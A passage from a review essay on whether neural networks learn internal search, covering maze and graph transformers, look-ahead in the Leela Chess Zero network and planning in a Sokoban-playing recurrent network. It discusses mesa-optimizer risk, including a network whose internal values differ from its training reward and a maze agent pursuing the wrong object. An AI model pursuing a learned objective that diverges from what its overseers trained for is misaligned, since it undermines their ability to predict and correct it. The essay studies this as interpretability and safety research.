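This probably doesn't explain the failures that Saparov and colleagues found. Eight layers of merging could in theory cover more than a hundred steps, far more than a graph with a few dozen nodes requires. Their networks had enough layers to run the algorithm but did not learn it in training.

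*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) describes a similar gap. Its small transformers learned to plan three steps ahead for most numbers of branches, but their skill fell to about zero as the depth or the number of branches increased. On deeper problems, the networks learned a local heuristic and never discovered the full procedure. The successful networks appeared to work backwards from the goal, as Brinkmann and colleagues' network did.

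### The maze project

In May 2023, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues announced in *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* that they were training small transformers to solve mazes in order to study mesa-optimization. They hoped to see what search looks like inside a network and how it might go wrong in unfamiliar mazes. They suggested that a network might discard dead ends, follow several paths in parallel and keep the shortest, or represent its target in a way that researchers could change. They also thought it fairly plausible that the networks would learn no systematic search.

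They started with mazes that have no loops, so only one route joins any two cells. Such a maze is also a tree, but its connections have no direction. Without the arrows in the small tree, someone climbing from 6 reaches 5 and then 2, where both 1 and 4 are possible next steps. Mazes therefore present choices in both directions.

Even so, a perfect score on these mazes would not be evidence of search, because a network could solve them without comparing routes. It could repeatedly discard every cell that has only one remaining neighbour, except the start and the target. In the small tree, this removes 4 and 7, then 3, and leaves the path. The project's announcement mentions that a recurrent network trained on pictures of mazes seemed to use this method.

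One paper from the project, *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023), studied two networks. The larger, with 9.6 million parameters, found exactly the right route through 82.4% of new mazes on a six-by-six grid. It reached the target in 99.2% of them, but only 84% of its routes avoided crossing walls. Probes could reconstruct most of the maze from this network's activations at the single token that marks the start of the path. The probes improved most during the parts of training when the network's performance improved most.

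In the smaller network, trained only on mazes without forks, Ivanitskiy and colleagues found an attention head that mostly attended to cells one step from the current one, taking the walls into account. But they found no clear map when they probed this network, so together the two findings don't explain how either network chooses a route. The evidence for a map in the larger network was also correlational, and some other networks solved mazes well without a map that the probes could detect.

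Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) then showed, in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, that networks use such maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on two six-layer transformers that solved about 95% of mazes. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. Some of the features stood for individual connections between cells. When the researchers switched one on, the network often produced a route through a connection that wasn't in the maze.

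Switching a feature on worked better than switching one off, but this comparison depends mainly on one network. The other failed every removal test because the researchers had to add a connection to the prompt so they could remove it, which made the prompt longer than any in training. That network could still sometimes use an extra connection when the researchers switched one on internally.

These experiments show that the networks build a map of the maze and that the map affects the route. A network would need a map both to compare routes and to discard dead ends. Neither paper identifies the procedure that turns the map into a route, so the project's original question about search remains open.

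### Fixed depth as a limit on search

A transformer has the same number of layers for an easy problem as for a hard one. How far it can see in one forward pass depends on how much each layer adds:

| Method | Greatest reach with L layers | With 6 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing one edge per layer | L − 1 | 5 |
| Merging reachable sets | about 2ᴸ | about 64 |
| Connectivity in Ye and colleagues' simplified transformer | 3ᴸ | 729 |

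The last two reach far because they do a lot of work in parallel. They can do this because the prompt lists the whole graph, which gives the network a token position for every node or edge. In a game such as chess, the input contains only the current board position, and the number of possible continuations multiplies with each move. A transformer would have to generate these continuations within its fixed number of layers, so it could probably consider only a few. A recurrent network can reuse its layers, and one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban appears to build its plans from both ends.

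A transformer can get around the limit by writing out its steps, since each new token brings another forward pass. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that two layers are enough for efficient depth-first search, which follows one branch to a dead end and then returns to an untried one. A one-layer transformer would need to be far larger to do the same. Each layer beyond the second doubles how far ahead the network can check for dead ends before each move. The paper also proves that training can produce the two-layer mechanism, but only with a fixed first layer and a specially designed set of graphs.

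Saparov and colleagues also trained networks to continue depth-first searches. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, though larger graphs still made learning harder. These networks try alternatives, but only over many forward passes, and their training examples demonstrated the search procedure.

Another approach, in *Thinking into the Future* (2026), trains a transformer to run several hidden steps ahead before it outputs each token. Looking ahead helps in a Sudoku, for example, when one empty cell could hold 1 or 3 but the next can only be 3, so the first must be 1. The method raised accuracy on nine-by-nine Sudokus from 15% to 35%. This gain suggests that ordinary transformers do too little computation before each token to look ahead on such problems. But since the researchers built in the extra steps, it doesn't show that a network would learn to look ahead by itself.

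### The four questions

On trees, the main chain contains only one path, so there is only one candidate. In the networks that merge reachable sets, each possible next step is a candidate.

The internal criterion in those networks is whether the goal can be reached from a candidate. This is a very limited objective because it is only pass/fail. On trees, the chain starts at the goal, so the network doesn't need to evaluate anything.

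**Does the score determine the output?** Saparov and colleagues traced merges that lead to the prediction, but they did not run the most direct test, which would be to edit a reachable set so that a wrong step looks right.

Training produced all of these procedures, except where the examples demonstrated the search. It is harder to tell whether the criterion could differ from the training loss, because the prompt specifies the goal each time. The maze network that passed through walls to reach its target doesn't settle the question. It may have learned to rank reaching the target above respecting walls, but a network that had only learned that paths end at the target would make the same mistake.

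## Look-ahead in the chess network Leela Chess Zero

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues named chess as a game where training might produce something like a tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of this in Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela's programmers built it to win games, unlike the path-finding transformers, which are research models. Jenner and colleagues found that in difficult positions, Leela's network represents a move two turns ahead and uses it to choose the current move. They did not test whether the network compares different lines of play.

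### The network without its search

The full engine combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. Programmers wrote this search, so the engine is an optimizer by design, like TreeQN. To study what the network itself had learned, Jenner and colleagues removed the search and kept only the policy network, which takes in a board position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single forward pass. A bot that uses a slightly smaller policy network without search has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

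Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and 109 million parameters. Each of the 64 squares is one token, and every token can attend to every other. In its final step, the network scores a move using only the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about future moves at the squares involved in those moves, so they looked there.

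### Choosing the puzzles

A strong player can choose a decent move in many positions without calculating ahead, so ordinary games are poorly suited to testing for look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three moves. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

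Jenner and colleagues kept a puzzle only if Leela gave at least 50% probability to each of the player's moves in the line, and a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave none of them more than 10%. They also discarded puzzles where the weak network gave the opponent's reply less than 50%, because the third move would then be hard to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained. The results therefore apply to difficult tactical positions that Leela solves, and they do not claim that Leela looks ahead everywhere. Filtering also made sacrifices more common. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, compared with 47% before filtering.

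In one puzzle, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. A rule that only counted pieces would reject the knight move because it gives up a knight for nothing. The move is good only because it allows the checkmate two turns later.

### Patching the square of a future move

To find where the network stores the information it needs, Jenner and colleagues patched in activations from an altered board, one square in one layer at a time. For each puzzle, they tried a few hundred small changes to the board, such as adding or removing a pawn, and chose one that made Leela stop choosing the winning move but hardly affected the weak network's output. Such a change should affect look-ahead but have little effect on a simple heuristic.

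The researchers measured the damage in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, lowered them by an average of 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

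In the knight puzzle, the two boards differed only at h6. Patching had the largest effect at h6 in the early layers, at h4 in the middle layers and at g6 in the late layers. The effect at h6 is unsurprising because the boards differ there, as is the effect at g6, because the network computes the knight move's score partly from that square. But nothing in the architecture makes h4 important for a knight move to g6.

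The second move's target square did not have a comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's reply may usually be obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the best reply does not make the first move look worse.

### Moving information between squares

They next looked for attention heads that could carry information from the third move back to the first. Patching one head at a time, they found that head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. Each head has 4,096 attention entries, one for every ordered pair of squares, and each entry sets how much information moves from one square to the other. In the knight puzzle, the relevant entry lets information move from h4 to g6.

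Zeroing this entry lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together did much less damage. The network has about 1.5 million attention entries, so such a large effect from one of them is good evidence that the network uses this route. However, the route is not general, because in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, zeroing the other 4,095 entries did more damage than zeroing this one. L12H12 may therefore be specialized for sacrifices.

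Other heads appear to compute the consequences of a future move. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move puts a rook on h4, a rook head could pass information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack. To test this, they used puzzles with more than three moves, so that the third move still had consequences to compute. In the heads for the piece making the third move, they blocked information from leaving the move's target square, except to the square the piece would come from. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

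### Reading the third move with a probe

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the target square of the third move. The probe is given the target square of Leela's chosen first move, compares the activation there with the activation at every other square, and picks the most likely target. On new puzzles, it was right 92% of the time from activations after layer 12, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. It could be this accurate only because each puzzle has a single best line that Leela plays correctly. The probe shows that the future move is present in the activations, and the patching and ablation experiments show that the network uses information stored at that move's target square.

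These results are strong evidence of look-ahead, but they do not completely rule out pattern recognition. A network could learn that a knight sacrifice on g6 is good when a rook can reach h4. It would then need information about h4 without working through the line. The altered boards exclude patterns that the weak network recognizes, but Leela's network has about 280 times as many parameters and could have learned many more. The piece-movement heads are harder to explain this way because they seem to apply general movement rules to a piece that has not yet arrived.

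### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, in which the player makes the odd-numbered moves and the opponent makes the even-numbered ones. Patching the fifth move's target square affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle, but the size of the effect depended on which moves shared a square. The effect was strong when the fourth move landed on the same square as the third and the fifth went elsewhere. It almost disappeared when the fifth move landed on the same square as the fourth.

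Cruz found the same pattern one round earlier, with the third move. He also found that L12H12 carried information from the fifth move's square to the first, and sometimes from the seventh. This suggests that the network reuses some of its mechanisms at different depths, which would be surprising if it had memorized tactics of each length separately. However, there are exceptions, and the evidence for the seventh move is weak. Patching its square had only a small effect, and a probe identified the square only slightly more often than in a random network.

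Alternative lines are more relevant to whether Leela searches. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela assigned at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, A and B, and high probability to one particular continuation after each. He excluded checkmates and required the two first moves and the two third moves to have four different target squares. Of about 4 million puzzles, 609 qualified.

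Damaging the activation at B's first square consistently raised the odds of A, and vice versa. This alone means little, because probabilities have to sum to 1 and the network computes a move's score directly from its target square. But damaging the square of B's third move often raised the odds of A as well. L12H12 also appeared to carry information from the third move of each line back to the first move of the same line, without mixing the two lines. The network therefore seems to represent two continuations at once and use both.

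Cruz concludes that Leela considers several move sequences, which seems right, but this does not show that the network compares them internally. Suppose A and B are the only plausible moves and have equal scores, so each has a probability of 50%. If the damage lowers B's score by 1, the final softmax raises A's probability to 73%, even if the network evaluated the two lines separately. To show that the network compares lines internally, researchers would have to find a quantity that rates each line and change it without changing the moves themselves. Cruz also acknowledges that his experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

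### Training on the results of a search

Leela's training strongly favors look-ahead in its network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, revised 2026) describes how the full engine plays games against itself and the policy network learns to imitate the results of the engine's search.

For each possible move, the search records the policy network's probability P, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions it has examined after that move. It repeatedly starts from the current position and, at every step, follows the move with the highest

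Q + cP × √(total visits) / (1 + N),

where c is a number that grows slowly with the number of visits. The first term favours moves that have led to good positions, and the second favours moves that the policy network recommends and the search has rarely tried. On reaching a new position, the search asks the network for move probabilities and for an estimate of the chances of a win, draw or loss. A separate output of the network, the value head, supplies this estimate, which then updates Q for the moves that led there.

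Suppose c is 1 and there are two moves. The first has a probability of 0.8 from the policy network and an average value of 0.2 after seven visits. The second has a probability of 0.2 and a value of 0.4 after one visit. The first scores 0.2 + 0.8 × √8/8 ≈ 0.48, and the second scores 0.4 + 0.2 × √8/2 ≈ 0.68, so the search tries the second move next. The search can therefore correct a poor recommendation from the policy network. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities match each move's share of the visits from the root.

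Jenner and colleagues studied a version of Leela that learned from searches run with an earlier network. It therefore had to reproduce in one forward pass what a search had found by examining many positions. Learned look-ahead is less surprising in such a network than in one trained only on wins and losses. Jenner and colleagues also acknowledge that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

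Still, the training data contained only the search's results, not its steps, whereas the depth-first searches that Saparov and colleagues used as training examples demonstrated the procedure itself. Leela's network may therefore have learned to predict the results without learning a search. Combining tactical patterns with look-ahead along one or two lines might be enough.

### Solutions that disappear from the output

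Sandmann and colleagues asked what happens when look-ahead finds the right move but the network plays another. They used a logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped after a given layer. For Leela, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the activations through the usual output stage. Policies from later layers played better. In a tournament, the policies from the middle layers were rated around 1,000, the one from the second-last layer 1,670, and the full network 2,268.

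The preferred move often changes between layers. In one puzzle that Leela solves, Black sacrifices a knight on g3 so that a rook can deliver checkmate on h6. After layer 6, the knight move was the favourite, with a probability of 27%. By layer 9, a queen check that loses the queen had 49%. At layer 12, the favourite was the rook move to h6, which works only after the knight sacrifice. The final output gave the knight move 88%.

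In other puzzles, the network ranks the right move first in an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using almost the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. To exclude puzzles where the network could not follow the winning line, they required it to assign a probability above 50% to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

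The look-ahead experiments gave much the same results on forgotten puzzles as on solved ones. The third move's target square was again unusually important, and removing the single entry in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. In one example, the right move's probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

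Showing that look-ahead produced the solutions in the intermediate layers is harder, because a heuristic might also have ranked the right move first for a while. Sandmann and colleagues therefore tested 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had indicated look-ahead and the right move still ranked first in the second-last layer. When they removed the L12H12 entry, the right move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they removed the head's other 4,095 entries. Also removing a similar entry in another head raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds, because information can travel by other routes, but they don't show how many of the forgotten solutions depend on look-ahead.

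### The preference for safe moves

The right moves in forgotten puzzles are mostly risky. About 87% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaces the solution with a quiet move, which neither captures a piece nor gives check. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was responsible. ("Safe" here means safe on the chessboard.)

To test this, they used measures from an older chess program, Stockfish 8, such as each king's safety and each side's threats. On positions from ordinary games, they calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change these measures on average. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers gave increasing weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

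They then steered the network by adding a vector that made it give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. They computed the vector's direction from ordinary games and chose its strength on a general set of 10,000 puzzles. Steering raised the share of these puzzles that the network solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 newly solved and 129 no longer solved. The same vector recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. Random vectors helped much less.

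This is good evidence that the preference contributes to the failures, but the 71.7% figure doesn't measure how many it causes. On the general set, the vector also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved without it, so it does more than recover forgotten solutions. Almost all the forgotten solutions begin with a capture, check or sacrifice, and a general push towards aggressive moves would help with such puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their safety measures were just proxies for these types of move, and found that this explained only part of the steering effect.

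### Whether the training target was at fault

The search that the policy network learns to imitate almost always favours the solutions the network dropped, so imitation probably doesn't explain why it dropped them. Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings used in training. On average, the right move received 93.1% of the visits, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have strongly favoured the solution. In 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, the second-last layer's policy was also closer to this target than the final output was.

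The last layer is still useful overall, since the second-last layer's top-ranked move was correct on only 76.7% of solved puzzles. The most plausible explanation for the forgotten puzzles is that favouring cautious moves helps in most training positions and the network does it too widely. In the full engine, the search corrects most of these mistakes. It solved 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when limited to eight positions and 99.1% with 2,048.

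### Inferring behaviour from an algorithm

Leela's output depends on both its look-ahead and how the later layers weight the result of that look-ahead relative to other factors. A researcher who had correctly identified the look-ahead but assumed that it determined the output would therefore predict Leela's move incorrectly in many forgotten puzzles, and someone who saw only Leela's wrong moves might mistakenly conclude that the network could not find the solutions.

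The same problem would arise if researchers found a complete search inside a network. They could not predict the network's behavior from the search's criterion alone, because other parts of the network might override the result. An override that works on familiar inputs might also fail on new ones, so a harmful search could still cause harm even if its choices rarely reached the output. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but they ran their causal experiments on only one, and they do not explain exactly how the late layers implement the preference for safety.

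### The four questions

In Cruz's puzzles with two plausible first moves, the network appears to represent a continuation for each. This is better evidence that a network represents several candidates than the single chain in the tree-climbing network, but it comes from only 609 carefully selected puzzles.

Researchers have not isolated an internal criterion that scores these lines against each other, though they have found circuits that score plans in a network that plays Sokoban. Leela's value head scores positions, but only the one the network receives as input. When Sandmann and colleagues played each move and ran the network again, the value head rated the position after the right move above the position after the network's choice in 97% of forgotten puzzles. If the policy network had compared moves internally using the same evaluations, it would almost never have made those choices.

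Look-ahead affects the network's output but does not always determine it. Without a known score for each line of play, researchers cannot run the more direct test of changing a score and checking whether the network's choice of move changes accordingly.

The network learned to look ahead through training, though its programmers helped by including in its input which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move. The network's preference for safe moves shows that a learned tendency can depart from the training target in unusual positions. But this preference seems to be a heuristic, and there is no evidence that it is the objective of an internal search.

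Jenner and colleagues suggest that networks like Leela could be useful for studying the risks of learned optimization. Jenner was more reserved in a forum post, also called *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, calling the results scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety". This seems fair, since the risks Hubinger and colleagues described depend on what a network searches for, and no one has identified a search objective in Leela.

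## Planning in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban

This section covers a recurrent network, not a transformer. The network carries an internal state from one step to the next and plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. It is included because researchers have described how it plans in more detail than for any other learned planner of similar complexity, and because Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, use it to answer "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The word "agentic" distinguishes their network from transformers that fit regressions, which may optimize something but do not act in an environment.

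### The game and the network

A Sokoban level is a grid with walls, boxes and targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, pushes a box by walking into it, and wins when every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a single bad push, such as one into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. The levels in this research are 10 by 10 squares, including a wall around the edge, with four boxes and four targets.

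*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network. Its core has three layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the level. To update a square, a layer combines the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours using sets of learned weights, called kernels, which are the same everywhere on the grid. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. It keeps the contents of its channels between moves, so it can continue a calculation over many moves.

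The network learned only from reward. Its training was model-free, which means it was given no rules of the game to simulate and no search procedure to run. In the version Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the reward was 10 for solving a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.1 for every step.

Guez and colleagues tested whether a network with no built-in structure for planning would learn to plan. After a billion steps of play, their network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. ATreeC, which is closely related to TreeQN and has the same kind of built-in tree, solved 57%.

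### Extra time to compute

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. A planner should do better with more time, so they made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while it kept computing on the unchanged board. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own copy of the network, with 1.29 million parameters, for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Six extra steps raised its solve rate by 4.7%.

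They also found that the network had learned to give itself extra time. Early in a level, it often walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. When the researchers made it stand still for the first six steps, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. In another test, they replaced each circle with the same number of steps standing still. In at least 60% of levels, the network then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps. The circles seem to matter mostly because they give the network more time to compute.

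Behaviour like this suggests planning but not necessarily search. A network that repeatedly improved a single guess would also benefit from more time.

### Reading and changing the plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same design and looked for plans inside it. For each square, they used a probe to predict whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the player's own movements. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer held for the square, yet it did far better than a probe given the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the grid, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

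To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then added vectors from the probes to the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and the long route's first move as planned. When they did this in the last layer, the player walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. Their examples suggest that the network formed a new plan rather than just changing its first move.

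The plans seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several parts growing at once. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. In some examples, the network appeared to plan an obvious route, run into an obstacle and switch to a longer one. Bush and colleagues based the comparison to bidirectional search on inspecting examples, and did not work out how the network extended or rejected a route.

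Taufeeque and colleagues had found similar plans in 2024, but tentatively concluded that the network did not search. They could not find a representation of each plan's value, and extra time did not help more on levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions. In 2025 they argued that the network had learned to search, because they had traced much of the mechanism in its weights.

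### Channels that store future pushes

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand. In 20 of them, each number represents a future push of a box in one direction. For example, a high value for a square in a "box right" channel means that the player will push a box on that square to the right. Another 10 channels represent the player's movements in the same way, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Most of the other 37 mark objects such as targets, select the next move or have no clear meaning.

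A plan is a trail of high values across neighbouring squares, such as "right", "right", "down". Two boxes may need to cross the same square at different times and in different directions, which would make such a trail ambiguous. The network handles this with short-term channels for roughly the next ten steps and long-term channels for pushes up to about 50 steps away. Once the first box has crossed, the network moves the later push from a long-term channel to a short-term one.

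To find out where the network stores its plans, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the memory of some channels. They replaced the channels' contents with what the network would have computed from the previous board alone, starting from a blank state. The channels still worked, but had lost everything the network had computed earlier.

| Channels that lost their memory | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
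| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row matters because erasing 59 channels would probably do more damage than erasing 37 even if all channels were equally important. The network evidently keeps most of its plan in the path channels, but the other channels also seem relevant.

In a second test, the researchers edited the box and player channels to make the network choose a different move, and succeeded in 88.1% of cases. The standard for success is lenient, because a case counts if the edit can produce any of the alternative moves. The 2024 probe for box movements scored 82.5% by a similar standard, although only 49.3% of the individual edits worked. Still, the newer method is simpler and slightly more effective, which supports the researchers' labels for the channels.

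### How a path grows and retreats

The first stage of the network marks possible starting points for paths at the boxes, the targets and the player. The kernels then extend these paths. If "box right" is active on a square, one kernel activates it on the next square to the right, where the push would put the box. Another activates it on the square to the left, since a box pushed right from there would arrive at the current square. Weaker kernels add turns by activating the channel for another direction.

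Paths from the targets grow backward, as in the transformer that climbed trees from the goal, but here they can meet paths growing forward from the boxes. To extend these paths, the kernels have to encode where each push leaves a box. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes the kernels as "part of a learned transition model", meaning a model that predicts what state an action leads to. Unlike TreeQN, this network developed its transition model without having a place for one built into its design.

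Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels spread these values back along a path, which weakens the path and can eventually remove it. Taufeeque and colleagues show this in a 20 by 20 level. A path growing backward from the target reaches a junction where it can continue straight up or turn. The kernels for straight lines are stronger than those for turns, so the path goes up, but it later runs into a wall. A negative value then spreads from the wall back towards the junction. As the first branch weakens, the branch that turns grows and meets the path from the box.

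When the researchers made the values at that wall positive, the network did not retreat, and its plan ran through the wall. They then searched 512 levels for moments when part of a plan faded next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as choosing between directions.

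The evidence from Sokoban goes well beyond the evidence from chess, because researchers can watch a route grow, fail and be replaced by another, and can prevent the replacement by changing the value that causes it.

### Choosing between two equal paths

In another example, the target is below and to the right of a box. The box can go down and then right, or right and then down, and the two routes are equally long. Both are visible in the path channels early in the first step of the game, and the box's square has similar values for "down" and "right". The kernels extend each route from both ends.

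The network can push the box in only one direction, so it has to break the tie between "down" and "right". On each square, the short-term channel for a direction strengthens itself and weakens those for the other directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism, because a small lead quickly becomes a large one. Here, "down" strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does. By the end of the second step, "down" is dominant on the box's square, and the kernels carry this choice along the rest of the route.

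As a simplified example with invented weights, suppose the values of "down" and "right" both start at 1. At each update, "down" becomes 1.6 times its value minus half the value of "right", and "right" becomes 1.5 times its value minus half the value of "down".

| Update | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 0.42 |
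| 5 | 3.10 | −0.40 |

The real network also limits how large the values can become, but the effect is similar. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active and the network could not settle on one.

The long-term channels are not part of this competition, so the network can keep a plan for a later push from a square while it first makes a different push from that square.

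The mechanism appeared after about 19 million steps of training, less than 1% of the total. Four other networks, trained from different random seeds, also developed path channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. The larger regression transformers seemed much less consistent across seeds.

### Solving a 40 by 40 level

The kernels apply the same rule to every square, so in principle they should work on larger grids. The network's output stage accepts only the training grid's size, but in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small probe that reads the next move from the last layer. With this change, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training grid in both dimensions.

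It could also solve the 20 by 20 level with the dead end, but not the 30 by 30 or 40 by 40 versions. The values in the path channels faded as a path grew, so the network could not extend its plan beyond about 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights of the kernels that update and maintain the network's state by 1.2 slowed the fading, and the network then solved the 40 by 40 version. With the same change, it solved zigzag corridors on grids up to 25 by 25, up from 15 by 15.

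This is good support for Taufeeque and colleagues' account, because they identified the problem and a possible repair by reading the path channels. It is weaker evidence that the network had learned a general method for large puzzles, because the researchers had to adjust the weights and tested the repair on levels they had built themselves. Stronger adjustments could also make the plan get stuck in a loop, with values elsewhere on the grid changing chaotically.

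### The missing step penalty

During training, each step reduced the network's reward by 0.1, so shorter solutions earned more reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the path channels do not include this penalty. The network still tends to choose short paths because the kernels extend every path by only a few squares per tick. A short path usually connects a box to a target first, and the winner-takes-all mechanism then suppresses the others.

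To separate the effect of a route's length from the effect of the time needed to complete it, they built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's state, leaving out the last two squares of each, so that both needed the same amount of work to finish. The network chose the longer route, whose last stretch was straight and so arrived with a higher value. When they left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter one, the network chose the shorter one.

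If both routes succeed, the longer one earns at least 0.6 less reward because it needs six more pushes. The network's internal values therefore differ from the training reward. Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference benign and present it as a real example of the mismatch that earlier researchers had worried about in mesa-optimizers.

The mismatch seems real but quite narrow. The researchers had to write half-finished routes into the network to reveal it. In normal play, the route that connects first is usually the shorter one. This is unlike the maze agent, which skilfully went to the wrong object.

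It is also debatable whether the penalty is missing from the network's objective or just stored elsewhere. Breadth-first search, a textbook method for finding paths, checks all squares one step away, then all squares two steps away, and so on. It tests only whether each square is the goal and never compares path lengths, but it still finds a shortest path because it reaches nearer squares first. The Sokoban network seems to work similarly. The values in its path channels represent whether a route leads to a target and avoids obstacles, while the speed at which paths grow favours short ones.

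This comparison supports Taufeeque and colleagues in one respect, because breadth-first search is clearly a search even though part of its preference is built into its dynamics. But the comparison also weakens the evidence that the network has a separate goal. If training built the preference for short paths into the kernels, the network may be pursuing much the same objective that the training reward specifies, by different means.

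### The four questions

The network represents several candidates at once. In the example of the two equal paths, both routes are active at first, and researchers can watch the network drop one. This evidence is clearer than the evidence from chess. However, the candidates are routes for a single box, not solutions to the whole level. The network represents each box's route separately, and Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain what determines when it switches from one box to another.

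The internal criterion is harder to judge. Targets add positive values to a path and obstacles add negative ones, the kernels spread both, and the path with the higher value usually survives. This is closer to an explicit score than anything researchers have found in the chess network. But the same numbers represent both the plan and its value, and the value of a whole path emerges from many local updates, so no single number measures it. Some differences in value also have nothing to do with how good a path is, such as the extra strength of "down". Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call it "sort of a value function" in a talk about this research, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, which seems about right.

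The network also has a separate output that estimates future reward, which training uses to judge how well the player is doing. Taufeeque and colleagues think this output probably accounts for path length by counting the active squares in the path channels, but it does not select the path.

**The score largely determines the output.** The network copies the box's chosen route into the player's channels, shifted by one square because the player has to stand behind the box to push it. Other channels then select the next move, and editing them changed the move in about 99% of cases. Changing the values at a wall or removing the competition between directions also changed the plan as the account predicts. But moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan for reasons the researchers can't explain.

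Training produced the kernels, the negative values and the competition between paths. The architecture applied one rule to every square, which helped because Sokoban's rules are the same everywhere, but it had no built-in search. The criterion could differ from the training reward, as the two routes of 13 and 7 squares show.

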